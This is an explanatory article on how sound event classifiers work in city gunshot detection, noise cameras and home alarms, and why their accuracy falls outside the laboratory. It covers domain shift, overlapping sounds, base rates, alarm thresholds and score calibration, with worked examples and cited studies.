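# Safety Risks of Sound Event Classifiers in City Monitoring, Security Listening and Alarms

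## How machines recognise sounds, and where cities and alarms use them

A sound event classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "gunshot" or "siren", to a piece of audio. Cities connect these programs to microphones on lamp posts and rooftops, and many households own a phone or smart speaker that contains one. The label matters for safety because it can lead to an alert, a message sent to a person or another machine, and the alert can bring a patrol car to someone's door. The subject is fairly young as an organised research field. Mesaros, Serizel and colleagues (2024), in *A decade of DCASE*, describe how a public contest gave researchers common recordings on which to compare their programs. The contest received 31 entries in 2013, its first year, and 428 in 2023.

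### From a bang to a patrol car

A microphone turns changing air pressure into a series of numbers, called samples, at a fixed rate. ShotSpotter, a widely used gunshot detection system, uses a network of outdoor microphones to detect and locate suspected gunfire and alert police. Its sensors take 48,000 samples a second, according to *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the company's own staff. Raw samples are hard to use for recognition because two recordings of the same door slam differ in nearly every number, so most systems first compute a spectrogram.

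A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness for the strength of each frequency at each moment. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, set out the usual procedure. The program cuts the audio into short frames of 10 to 30 milliseconds, which often overlap by half. It fades each frame out at its edges, so that the cuts themselves do not add false frequencies, and then applies a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency the frame contains. For frame *f*, with *w* samples, the strength of frequency number *k* is

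$$X_f(k) = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{w-1} h(n)\,x_f(n)\,e^{-j2\pi nk/w}\right|$$

where *x* stands for the samples and *h* for the fading. Each frame yields one column of numbers, and the columns side by side form the spectrogram.

Most systems then compress the frequency axis to match human hearing. They use the mel scale, which is based on listeners' judgements of pitch and converts a frequency *f* in hertz to 2595 × log₁₀(1 + *f*/700). The step from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers 521 mels and the step from 4,000 to 5,000 only 217, so high sounds are grouped into broader bands and lose more detail than low ones. As a basic setup, Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues (2021), in *Sound Event Detection*, recommend 40 mel bands, with energy on a logarithmic scale, in windows of 40 milliseconds. With half-overlapping windows, this reduces ten seconds of audio from 480,000 samples to about 20,000 numbers. The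 blast from a gun's muzzle lasts only about 2 milliseconds on an open range, so a 40-millisecond window blurs its timing, but a much shorter window would blur neighbouring pitches.

The spectrogram goes into a neural network, a program with many adjustable weights. During training, developers give the network labelled recordings, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's output closer to the labels. The network learns whatever patterns separate the labelled examples, whether or not a person would have chosen them. Those patterns may work less well on new recordings. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) reports on five networks that sorted clips into 41 classes. The networks were right on 97 to 99% of training clips and 81 to 90% of test clips.

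Many of these networks use designs that engineers first developed for photographs, but McLoughlin and colleagues warn that spectrograms resemble photographs only partly. A cat is still a cat if it moves to the corner of a photograph, but a shape that grows or moves up the frequency axis of a spectrogram may represent a different sound.

The network outputs a score for each class, usually between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, the score above which the system treats a sound as detected. Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues give 0.5 as the simple choice, though developers can tune the threshold to their data.

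### One label, or a timeline

Sound classification labels a whole clip. Sound event detection also marks when each sound starts and stops, even when sounds overlap. A detector fills in a grid with a row for each class of sound and a column for each short stretch of time, and each cell is marked "active" or "not active". If a siren, a shout and a breaking window coincide, three rows can be active at once, whereas a single-label classifier can report only one of them.

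The last step of a single-label classifier typically makes its scores add up to 1, so the classes compete, and some score rises even when the sound belongs to none of them. A detector scores each class independently and can leave all the scores low. Because its raw grid of results tends to flicker, software deletes fragments too short to be plausible (half a second is too short for a passing car, in an example from Mesaros and colleagues) and fills brief gaps. These rules are guesses about how long real events last, so the software also deletes real events that are shorter than expected.

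### The chain in a working gunshot system

A deployed system has more stages than the textbook version. According to Calhoun and colleagues (2021), each ShotSpotter sensor first looks for a sudden rise in sound and discards any pulse below a set level. It then measures the first 250 milliseconds of each remaining pulse and sends the measurements to a central computer, which works out the location from differences in arrival time. Sound travels about 343 metres a second at 20 °C, so if one sensor picks up the bang a tenth of a second before another, the source is about 34 metres closer to the first. The points that fit this difference form a curve. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the source lies where the two cross. *San Francisco's Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology*, by SoundThinking, which sells the system, gives three sensors as the minimum for an alert. However, the curves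 from three sensors can cross at two points, and a fourth sensor is then used to determine which one is the source.

The learned classifier runs only after that. The system fetches two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors and builds an image from each. The images contain waveforms, spectrograms, the positions of recent incidents nearby and a record of the time. ResNet, a network for classifying photographs, scores both images, and the system combines the scores to minimise missed gunshots. Because the images include more than sound, the same bang could in principle score differently on a street with several recent incidents.

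The network learned to reproduce the judgments of the company's human reviewers, who supplied the training labels. Calhoun and colleagues write that for the vast majority of incidents there were no shell casings or video to check the labels against, and they expect some labels to be wrong.

Human reviewers also check the classifier's output. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* describes staff at a round-the-clock centre who confirm each event, and puts the whole process, from shot to police screen, at under 60 seconds. Reviewers have only a short clip to judge from. The company's San Francisco page describes one second of audio on either side of the sound, while *Police Technology*, from the Illinois state research body ICJIA, gives two seconds before and four after. Review can introduce errors as well as remove them. Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key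 human role in gunshot tech* recounts a case in which a reviewer changed the software's label for a sound to gunshot. That change either recovered a real gunshot the software had missed or created a false alert.

The last link is the action. Officers drive to the place on the map, and they arrive expecting a person with a gun.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alert for an event that did not happen. A missed event is a real event for which the system sent no alert. Take an invented month in which a gunshot detection system judges 1,000 loud bangs, 100 of them real gunshots:

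| | Gunshot | Other sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | 80 | 40 (false alarms) | 120 |
| No alert | 20 (missed events) | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real events, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real events that produce an alert, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The system classified 940 of the 1,000 bangs correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 94% accuracy even though one patrol in three responded to a false alarm. A higher threshold would usually reduce false alarms but increase missed events.

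The counts depend on how evaluators define one event. Mesaros and colleagues describe two conventions. Evaluators can divide time into segments of, say, one second and score each segment, or they can match whole events and allow a timing error of, say, 200 milliseconds at the start and end. A program that breaks one long scream into three pieces may score well on segments but badly on whole events.

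In the laboratory, somebody knows which column of the table each sound belongs in, but on the street often nobody does. An alert is unconfirmed if no evidence turns up either that the event happened or that it did not, so it fits neither column. Denver's police found shell casings after 6,672 of 25,217 ShotSpotter alerts between 2020 and June 2026, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). The other alerts cannot all be counted as false alarms, since a revolver keeps its casings and a shooter can pick them up, but they cannot be counted as gunshots either. Missed events are even harder to count, because a shot that the sensors discarded and nobody reported does not appear in anyone's figures.

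### Where these systems work

Gunshot detection systems are the best-known use. SoundThinking says its ShotSpotter system is in more than 180 cities. Denver is phasing it out by the end of 2026, while Phoenix has just renewed a rival product, FireFLY, for five years and up to $6.1 million, as Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*. Both systems rely on learned classifiers, though FireFLY gives the police themselves the audio in near-real time. These systems typically fail by confusing similar sounds. In *SoundThinking’s Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, Max (2023) lists firecrackers, backfiring cars, loud mufflers, jackhammers and nail guns among the noises that people or machines can mistake for gunfire. He heads the forensic science division of a public defender's office and writes as an opponent, but his list is hard to dispute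 because a gunshot is identified mainly by its sharp onset and quick decay, and all of these noises have both.

A noise camera is a roadside device that measures vehicle noise, finds its source and photographs the number plate. It doesn't need a learned classifier to find the source. Instead, it has several microphones in a fixed pattern and computes the direction of the sound from tiny differences in arrival time, a technique called beamforming. The Dutch maker Sorama uses 64 microphones and is only exploring whether AI could recognise the type of vehicle, according to *Noise-detecting speed camera can catch “jerk car” in the act* (Vels, 2026). Fairfax County in Virginia plans a pilot from January with five microphones, two cameras and lidar (distance measurement by laser), under a state limit of 95 decibels. A police officer will review every case before a ticket goes out, according to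 *Fairfax County to Pilot Automated Sensors for Loud Muffler Enforcement in January* (2026).

A noise camera measures loudness and does not classify sounds, so it cannot mistake a firework for a pistol shot. It can, however, misjudge the level or attribute the noise to the wrong car. techAU's *EPA using acoustic monitoring on suburban streets to fine ICE vehicles*, on a trial in the Australian state of Victoria, reports that the cameras can find the source even when vehicles drive alongside each other in heavy traffic. Rotterdam's trial, by contrast, is meant to establish whether the cameras link the sound to the correct vehicle, as Jacobs explains in *Rotterdam to test cameras that detect noisy vehicles*. Some urban noise sensors both measure loudness and classify sounds. SONYC, a research network in New York, did this, using a classifier to identify sources such as jackhammers.

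Aggression and scream detectors raise an alarm at distressed or angry voices in places such as schools and care homes, or on a person's own phone. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes a phone system that uses a learned classifier to alert friends, or the police, when its owner screams. Household appliances could set it off. Extra filtering brought the false alarm rate down to about 1%, which is about 15 minutes of false alarms per user per day. Further stages reduced this to one message to friends every three or four hours. That is still six to eight messages a day from one phone, and friends may well stop reading them.

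Home devices use learned classifiers to recognise breaking glass or a beeping smoke alarm, and send a notice to the owner's phone. Smoke alarms are easier to recognise because they repeat a fixed pattern, while glass sounds different each time it breaks. The device detects the alarm's beep rather than the smoke, so if the smoke alarm's battery is dead, the alarm doesn't sound and the device sends no notice.

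### Four kinds of harm

The most visible harm comes from acting on a false alarm. *Gunshot Detection*, an overview by the digital rights group EFF, points to police officers who expect gunfire and meet people who are merely out on the street. False alarms also harm drivers, school pupils and care workers, though less severely.

When a system misses an event, the failure is harder to notice because the system does nothing. *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (Su, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical break-in where a security system fails to detect breaking glass. The burglar causes this with an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong, but ordinary background noise can have the same result. The harm is greatest where people rely on the device and have stopped checking or calling for help themselves.

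A system can also detect a real event but attribute it to the wrong source or location. It may flag one vehicle for noise over the limit that came from a motorcycle in the next lane, or detect a real gunshot but place it a few houses away on the map. Precision and recall, as defined above, do not capture this error because the alert corresponds to a real event.

The last harm, recording what should not be recorded, can happen even when the classifier makes no mistakes. A microphone installed to detect gunshots also picks up any other sound that is loud enough, and in the 2021 design each ShotSpotter sensor kept 30 hours of audio. SoundThinking says its system does not listen for voices, but according to EFF, police have used voices from gunshot detection recordings as evidence in court.

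## Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Precision and recall measure a classifier's performance on one set of recordings. Both usually fall on another street because the audio there differs from the training audio, a difference researchers call domain shift. It matters most where real events are rare, since even a small rise in the error rate can then produce more false alarms than real alerts. Several causes tend to act together, and few experiments separate them.

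### The microphone

No microphone is equally sensitive to all frequencies, so each one adds its own pattern of brighter and darker bands to every spectrogram. If all the training audio comes from one device, the network cannot learn which bands come from the sound and which from the device.

Dileep, Sharma and Rajan (2026), in *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification*, measured how a change of recording device affects a related task, in which a program labels a recording with its setting, such as a park or a bus. Their best network correctly labeled 84.5% of clips from the recorder that supplied the training audio, and 61 to 65.5% of clips from five other devices. Three of the five were simulated by applying another device's response to the first recorder's audio. For those three, the response itself probably accounts for most of the drop in accuracy.

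One remedy, domain adaptation, needs recordings from the new device but no labels for them. In the version that Dileep and colleagues found most dependable, a second network learns to identify which device made each recording, and training pushes the classifier towards features that don't reveal the device. The method recovered about half of the lost accuracy on four of the five devices and almost none on the fifth.

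A developer who knows which microphones a city will install can instead tune a copy of the classifier for each microphone model. Schmid, Primus and colleagues tried this in *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (2025), using a small network that fits on a cheap sensor. Before tuning, the network scored 62.8% on the main recorder and 42.6 to 48.1% on three devices absent from training. Tuning raised the average over all devices from 50.7 to 51.9%, but it didn't help with the three unfamiliar devices because there were no recordings to tune on. A city that replaces a discontinued microphone with a new model likewise can't tune the classifier for it until someone makes recordings with it.

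Accuracy can fall when microphones are wired in a different order at a new site. *Towards Accurate and Robust Surveillance Roadside IVD via Trackletized Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares systems that use cameras and a row of microphones to find vehicles with idling engines. At a second site, where the microphone channels arrived in a different order, the performance of earlier models built for this task fell to near zero. The paper's own model performed much better, but its developers first used labelled recordings from the new site to work out the channel order.

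### Distance, echo and noise

A distant microphone picks up a sound together with its echoes. Let *s* be the sound at its source and *h* the impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the source made a single, infinitely short click. The recording is then

$$r(t) = \int_0^{\infty} h(\tau)\,s(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The sound that reaches a microphone is a sum of delayed and weakened copies of the original. *Machine learning in acoustics* (2019) points out that a recording therefore depends on both the source and its surroundings. A wall 17 metres behind the microphone reflects a copy that arrives about a tenth of a second late, or some fifty times the length of a muzzle blast. Between tall buildings, the copies merge into a long tail and hide the quick decay that helps to identify a gunshot. This may be part of the reason why ShotSpotter has missed gunshots in dense Manhattan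 streets.

Tests on clean, close recordings reveal little about how much accuracy will fall outside the laboratory. *FFASR* (2026) measured this problem in speech recognition. With the microphone close to the speaker, every system got between 3.8 and 5.4% of words wrong. Echo and noise widened the differences between systems, and the heavily compressed models fell furthest behind. During stretches of pure noise, some systems produced whole sentences that nobody had spoken. If the same holds for sound events, street sensors would be especially prone to errors, because they often have room only for a compact model.

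Gunshot research has the same gap between clean tests and the street. In *Certus Caliber Classification Gunshot Dataset (C3GD)*, Gurny and Quinn (2026) trained a network to tell 18 calibres apart, and it reached 98% accuracy on test recordings. They recorded on two farms and in a gravel pit, without notable traffic or speech, and they warn that the data do not represent the echoes of cities or interiors. Results can be much worse in field trials. In *Deploying Acoustic Detection Algorithms on Low-Cost, Open-Source Acoustic Sensors for Environmental Monitoring*, researchers fired 65 shotgun rounds along a line of sensors in dense rainforest. The first version of their detector caught about 57% of shots at ranges of up to 800 metres. They then used the new recordings to rebuild it.

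Background noise reduces accuracy by masking the sound to be detected. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the two in decibels; at −5 decibels, the noise has about three times the power of the signal. *Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection* (2025) tests a network that removes the noise of moving military vehicles before a detector processes the recording. At −5 decibels, the detector found 70% of blasts in the validation recordings, but only 55% when the shots came from a calibre missing from the training data. The network had apparently learned something about particular guns as well as about noise.

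A new site changes echo, distance and noise at once. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Traffic Monitoring* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises cars and buses from vibrations in a buried optical fibre. Its accuracy fell by up to 17.7% on a second street, to 69.9% on the worst stretch.

### Sounds that overlap

City sounds usually overlap. *Fine-grained Soundscape Control for Augmented Hearing* (2026) tests its detector for 20 everyday sounds on five-second mixtures of one to five of them. It reports F1, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

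| F1 score | Alone | Two sounds at once | Five sounds at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.969 |
| Siren | 0.883 | 0.869 | 0.851 |
| Glass breaking | 0.927 | 0.791 | 0.736 |
| Gunshot | 0.866 | 0.752 | 0.682 |

Accuracy falls most for the sounds that security systems most need to catch, and a single competing sound causes much of the drop. A bang fills only a few columns of the spectrogram, which another sound can easily cover, whereas an alarm clock repeats, so parts of it remain visible in the gaps. The detector also most often confused hammers, door knocks, gunshots and breaking glass with one another, even when nothing else was audible.

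Overlapping sounds are harder to classify in short clips. With five sounds present, average F1 was 0.874 on ten-second clips and 0.747 on two-second clips. ShotSpotter's 2021 classifier also received two seconds of audio from each sensor.

### What synthetic mixtures and web clips hide

Marking the start and end of every sound in a real recording is slow and expensive. Many developers therefore use software to mix isolated sounds into a background at chosen times, which produces exact labels automatically. Others collect clips from the web. Both kinds of audio can be useful for training, but if the test set comes from the same source, it shares the training audio's quirks, and the score does not reflect the drop in accuracy outside the laboratory.

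Synthetic sounds carry traces of how they were made. *Doppelganger* (2026) examines two widely used audio networks whose internal features developers use to compare and search for sounds. Using one network's features, a very simple classifier separated real from synthetic sound effects with a score of 0.88 to 0.90 out of 1. Both networks were also worse at matching sounds of the same kind when one was real and the other synthetic than when both were real or both were synthetic. In wildlife monitoring, *Robust Bioacoustic Detection via Richly Labelled Synthetic Soundscape Augmentation* (2025) found that a detector performed clearly worse on real recordings than on synthetic test audio.

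Synthetic training data can still improve accuracy on real recordings. *A Robust Framework for Sound Event Localization and Detection on Real Recordings* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest entry that had to identify sounds in real rooms and their directions. Trained only on the small set of real recordings, it had an F-score of 17%. Adding synthetic scenes raised this to 40%, and adding random variations of the audio raised it to 46%. The score reached 54% when the team used more outside sounds and kept half of each training round real, so that the more plentiful synthetic scenes did not dominate. Testing on real recordings let the team see which changes helped.

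Web clips have a different flaw. Sites compress the audio, which often permanently removes high frequencies. A recording at 48,000 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 24,000 hertz, but Gurny and Quinn found that many gunshots in one published dataset from YouTube had nothing above 16,000 hertz. A street sensor does capture the higher frequencies missing from those clips.

Gunshot benchmarks can also leave out the harder task of telling gunshots from other sounds. In a second paper, *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification*, Gurny and Quinn (2026) reported that a network scored 96.7% at telling calibres apart on more than 22,000 recordings, all of them gunshots. They acknowledge that detection would also need relevant sounds other than gunshots, such as construction noise.

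### Recordings from real homes

To test detectors on real recordings, *RealDESED* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,710 clips that 652 people recorded at home, mostly on mobile phones, as part of a university course. The clips average about 24 seconds and cover 15 household sounds, from footsteps to vacuum cleaners. The team kept each person's recordings together in either the training or the test set, so the test covers homes that are new to the detector.

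The labels in RealDESED came from 645 annotators, who marked where each sound began and ended. An average of about 2.5 people worked on each recording, and they often disagreed about timing. The team measured agreement by dividing the time that two people both marked by the time that at least one of them marked. If one person marks a tap as running from 0 to 10 seconds and another from 2 to 12, they share 8 of 12 seconds, so their agreement is 0.67. The average was 0.694. Reviewers then compared and corrected the marks in all the validation and test recordings and about a third of the training set, which raised agreement to 0.862. They could see the earlier marks as they worked, so the higher figure reflects correction more than independent agreement.

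Much of the disagreement about when a sound event ends, or how many events there are, has no right answer, because footsteps fade gradually and several barks may count as one event or as many. A strict scoring rule counts such differences as errors. In *Improving Sound Event Detection Metrics*, Ferroni, Azcarreta and colleagues (2020) showed that the usual fixed margins around the start and end of an event are stricter for some lengths of sound than for others. They favour the polyphonic sound detection score (PSDS), which is based on how much the detected and labelled events overlap.

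The version called PSDS1 works as follows, with the settings that Ebbers, Haeb-Umbach and Serizel (2022), in *Threshold Independent Evaluation of Sound Event Detection Scores*, describe. A detection is valid if at least 70% of it lies within labelled events of the same class; otherwise it is a false alarm. A labelled event counts as found if valid detections cover at least 70% of it. Evaluators repeat the count at every possible threshold and plot the share of events found against the number of false alarms per hour. The score for one class is the average height of this curve between 0 and 100 false alarms an hour. To score a whole system, the standard version takes the mean μ over all classes at each false alarm rate *e* and subtracts the standard deviation σ, a measure of how unequal the classes are:

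$$\text{PSDS1} = \frac{1}{100}\int_0^{100}\big[\mu(e)-\sigma(e)\big]\,de$$

A perfect detector scores 1. The score suits comparisons between detectors because no one can improve it by picking a lucky threshold. It is less useful to someone buying an alarm because it averages performance over false-alarm rates as high as 100 an hour, which no household or police force would tolerate.

The best detector that Schmid and colleagues built for RealDESED averaged 0.731 over the 15 classes, or 0.573 after the deduction for uneven performance across classes. Vacuum cleaners scored 0.968 and running water 0.925. Short sounds scored lowest, with 0.512 for opening or closing a door and 0.442 for a light switch, probably partly because a brief click can fail the timing rule by a fraction of a second. The average was 0.925 on PSDS2, a variant of the metric that allows larger timing errors but penalizes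 confusion between classes more heavily. PSDS2 is arguably the better guide for alarms, where the right label matters more than the exact time.

RealDESED is still an easier test than an ordinary home. The organisers asked for clearly audible target sounds and did not allow speech, and some target sound is present for 78% of the recorded time. The classes do not include breaking glass, screams or smoke alarms. Even in these easier conditions, scores varied with the type of phone, the room and whether the person carried the phone or put it down.

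### Drone detectors near the front line

Few published studies test a classifier on working sensors in a new place and season. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) does so with microphones used to detect small drones in Ukraine. All three researchers are affiliated with Zvook, the Ukrainian organisation that supplied the recordings. Some of the microphones are on communication towers, 10 to 40 metres up. The others, on which the detector had to recognise small drones, are about a metre above the ground near the front, amid speech, music and machinery.

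The team trained its models on audio from controlled field tests away from combat. It tuned them on winter recordings, some from field tests and some from combat zones, and ran the final test on spring recordings from combat-zone sites that were not in the earlier sets.

| F1 for small drones | Winter validation | Spring test |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made open-source model | 42.8% | 55.4% |
| Zvook's existing model | 96.4% | 69.1% |
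| The team's starting model | 91.4% | 49.8% |
| The team's best single model | 97.1% | 78.6% |

The best single model missed about a quarter of the drone clips in spring, although the winter results alone suggested that the problem was nearly solved. The headline gain, from 55.4 to 78.6%, compares the new model with one that other developers had trained on other recordings. Zvook's existing model is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same full training set, and the new model beat it by 9.5 points. Combining two models raised F1 to 82.2%.

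Mixing background noise from both microphone types into the training clips was the most effective remedy. It raised recall from 45 to 77% but lowered precision from 87 to 74%. A later change let the network keep more detail about separate frequency bands, which restored much of the precision but reduced recall somewhat. The team also tried a spectrogram that turns down steady noise such as wind. With both changes in place, training on about ten times as many drone clips from the same field tests raised F1 by less than one point, so these clips were evidently a poor substitute for recordings from the front.

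Vilhurin and colleagues also tested how well a model could tell the two microphones apart from background noise alone, using a score where 100% means perfect separation and 50% means guessing. On the test recordings, the score fell from 97% with the starting set-up to 69% with the improved one, so the remedies had removed much of the microphone's signature. But on the validation recordings, the score with the improved set-up was still almost 100%. The researchers suspect that those recordings contained too few kinds of noise, which would let a model recognise the noise instead of the microphone.

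The winter and spring recordings differed mainly in their background noise. The network represented drone sounds similarly in both seasons, but noise from the ground-level microphones was still easy to sort by season after the remedies. Because the spring recordings also came from new sites, it is unclear how much of that difference was due to the season.

### Sounds that belong to no class

All the remedies so far assume that every sound belongs to one of the classifier's classes. Real streets also produce sounds that fit none of them, and tests often leave these sounds out. *A Hierarchical Method for Environmental Sounds Recognition in Complex Acoustic Scenes* (2026) reports a field trial on the noise-monitoring platform of the Chinese city of Tianjin. Before scoring the system, the researchers discarded 212 of the 1,000 recordings as invalid because they contained "unclassifiable noises".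 In normal operation, nobody removes such recordings before the system classifies them.

Newer systems let a user describe the wanted sound in words, which in principle removes the fixed list of classes, though the user still has to know what to ask for. *QC-MI-OVSEL* (2026) tests systems of this type, which must also locate the sound. F1 fell from 57% on familiar kinds of sound to 34% on new ones, while the tested change in acoustics made little difference. Rewording the request also lowered F1, from 50% to 38%.

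Open-world sound event detection addresses the harder case, where nobody has named the new sound in advance. *Towards Open World Sound Event Detection* (Pham, Le and Le, 2026) defines the task as a cycle in which the detector labels the sounds it knows and marks other events as "unknown", a person names some of the unknowns, and the detector learns them as new classes. The paper's model scores each candidate event separately for whether anything happened and for which known class fits. This separation lets it learn what events have in common, whatever their class.

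The team tested the model on URBAN-SED, a synthetic set of city sounds with ten classes, and introduced the classes in three stages. At first the model had learned to recognize only air conditioners, idling engines and jackhammers, so gunshots and sirens were among the unknowns. It found 28.6% of the unknown events at this stage and 33.4% after it had learned three more classes. The best results among the earlier methods the team adapted were 21.4% and 29.3%. On DESED, a set of household sounds, the new model found only 18.3% and 14.0%. Some of these misses may be events that the model detected but timed badly, because an event counted only if its start and end times were roughly correct.

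Training the model on new classes also made it worse at recognizing the old ones. F1 on the first three city sounds fell from 48.4% to 23.5% after training on the next three, even though the training data still included at least 200 examples of each old class. An operator who adds a "firework" class to a gunshot detector would therefore need to test the gunshot class again.

Pham and colleagues raised the share of unknown events the model found from 28.6 to 36.2% by allowing it 30 candidate events per clip instead of 18. They did not measure how many false alarms this added, or how often the model marked a sound as unknown when no event had occurred, because the datasets do not label every sound that might count as an event.

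## Rare events, thresholds and false alarms

Gunshots are rare compared with other loud bangs in a city, even where shootings are frequent. The base rate, which is the share of target events among all the sounds the system judges, is therefore usually very low. This means that most of a classifier's alarms can be false even if it labels almost every sound correctly.

### How the base rate limits precision

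Let *b* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false alarm rate, meaning the share of all other sounds that set off an alert. Out of *N* sounds, *bN* are real events, and *RbN* of them produce alerts. The other (1 − *b*)*N* sounds produce *F*(1 − *b*)*N* false alarms. The share of true alerts, or precision, does not depend on *N*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR+(1-b)F}$$

In a hypothetical city, a system classifies 10,000 loud bangs a day, 10 of which are gunshots. With a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, it sends about 9.5 true alerts and 100 false alarms a day, a precision of 8.7%. It classifies 99% of the bangs correctly, but a system that never sent an alert would classify 99.9% correctly.

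Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would rise only to 9.1% even if the system caught every gunshot. For precision to reach 90% with the present recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 9,500. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concludes that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for programs that watch computer networks for break-ins.

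Precision also varies from place to place. In a quieter district, with one gunshot among 10,000 bangs, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.9%. A buyer cannot predict this from the recall and false alarm rate alone, because neither depends on the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that the ROC curve, a common test summary that plots recall against the false alarm rate, does not depend on it either.

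People tend to neglect the base rate when they estimate such figures in their heads. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes a known remedy, counting cases instead of combining percentages. The table below counts cases for the hypothetical city. The second row adds a human reviewer who passes on 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. In the third row, domain shift has tripled the classifier's false alarm rate to 3%.

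| Alerts per day | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| Classifier and reviewer | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| The same after domain shift | 9.0 | 30 | 23% |

The reviewer improves precision more than fivefold and misses about one gunshot every two days, but more than half of the alerts that reach the police are still false. After the domain shift, more than three quarters are false, although the system catches as many gunshots as before. The third row is probably optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer still rejects nine false alerts in ten. The reviewer must now judge about 310 clips a day instead of 110, and an unfamiliar bang that the network misclassifies as a gunshot may sound like one to a person too.

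### A month of recordings from a forest

A gunshot classifier built to track hunting in the protected forests of Belize was less precise where gunshots were rarer. Katsis, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of gunshots in tropical forests using convolutional neural networks*, set its threshold to catch 95% of the gunshots in a validation set. About 96% of the clips in that set were background sound, and precision was 85%. They then ran the classifier on a month of recordings from a reserve more than 60 kilometres away, where about 99.99% of the clips were background. It flagged 35 of 168,959 clips. The researchers listened to all 35 and found 20 gunshots, a precision of 57%.

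The false alarm rate was lower than on the validation set. At the validation rate, the month would have brought more than 600 false alarms, but there were 15. The validation rate was probably high because the team had stocked its background recordings with sounds that resemble gunshots. Precision still fell because gunshots were so much rarer that 15 false alarms made up nearly half of the alerts. Recall in the new reserve is unknown because nobody could listen to the other 168,924 clips, so Katsis and colleagues assumed it was still 95%.

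The team also compared four versions of the classifier, each with its threshold set for 95% recall. With 600 background clips in the training data, precision on the validation set was 5%, with or without random alterations to the training images. With 28,195 background clips, precision was 10% without the alterations and 85% with them. Developers who want fewer false alarms from a gunshot classifier may therefore gain most from adding recordings of other sounds.

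### Choosing a threshold by cost

An operator who cannot retrain the classifier can still change its threshold. The next table uses the same hypothetical city, without the reviewer, and adds invented results for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Gunshots missed per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| High | 2.0 | 10 | 44% |

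The least harmful threshold depends on how much worse a missed gunshot is than a false alarm. The high threshold is best if a missed gunshot is less than about 60 times as bad, the middle one if it is between 60 and 1,000 times as bad, and the low one only if it is more than 1,000 times as bad. This ratio will differ between cities. A missed gunshot matters less where neighbours would phone the police anyway, and a false alarm matters more where armed officers are likely to confront whoever is on the street.

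The same reasoning gives a rule for a single sound. Let *p* be the probability that it is a gunshot. An alert is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying silent, *p* × *C*(miss), exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − *p*) × *C*(false), which means that

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

An operator who keeps the common default threshold of 0.5 is treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 60 times worse than a false alarm, the appropriate threshold drops to 0.016.

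*Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds* (Ghani, Baier and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to favour recall when they monitor rare species and can check the results by hand, and precision when false alarms trigger costly action. Gunshot alerts fit both descriptions, so the choice is hard. Katsis and colleagues could accept a low threshold because someone would listen to the clips later and no ranger had to respond immediately. They doubted that real-time alerts would be practical, partly because of false alarms.

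Another approach is to set a limit on false alarms and catch as many events as possible within it. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a system that uses sound to warn of hidden hazards on the road. The system judges many short stretches of audio, so even a small percentage of false alarms adds up quickly. A limit of 1% led to 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, and a limit of 5% led to 262. These figures are rough because the test had only about six minutes of hazard-free audio, so each false alarm added almost ten to the hourly rate. But a driver or a dispatcher can at least judge a limit stated in alarms per hour.

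### Why a score is not a probability

The cost rule requires the probability that a sound is a gunshot. A network's score lies between 0 and 1 but usually is not a probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. *Uncertainty Calibration for Deep Audio Classifiers* (2022) gives the example that 40% of the clips a calibrated classifier scores at 0.4 for a label should have that label.

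The mixture of sounds in the training data is a common source of error. Katsis and colleagues repeated their gunshot clips until these made up half of the training set, because a network tends to favour the background class when gunshots are rare in training. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on such an even mixture, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the sound is a gunshot. On a street where only one bang in 1,000 is a gunshot, the same score means odds 999 times lower, or 99 to 999, which is a probability of 9%.

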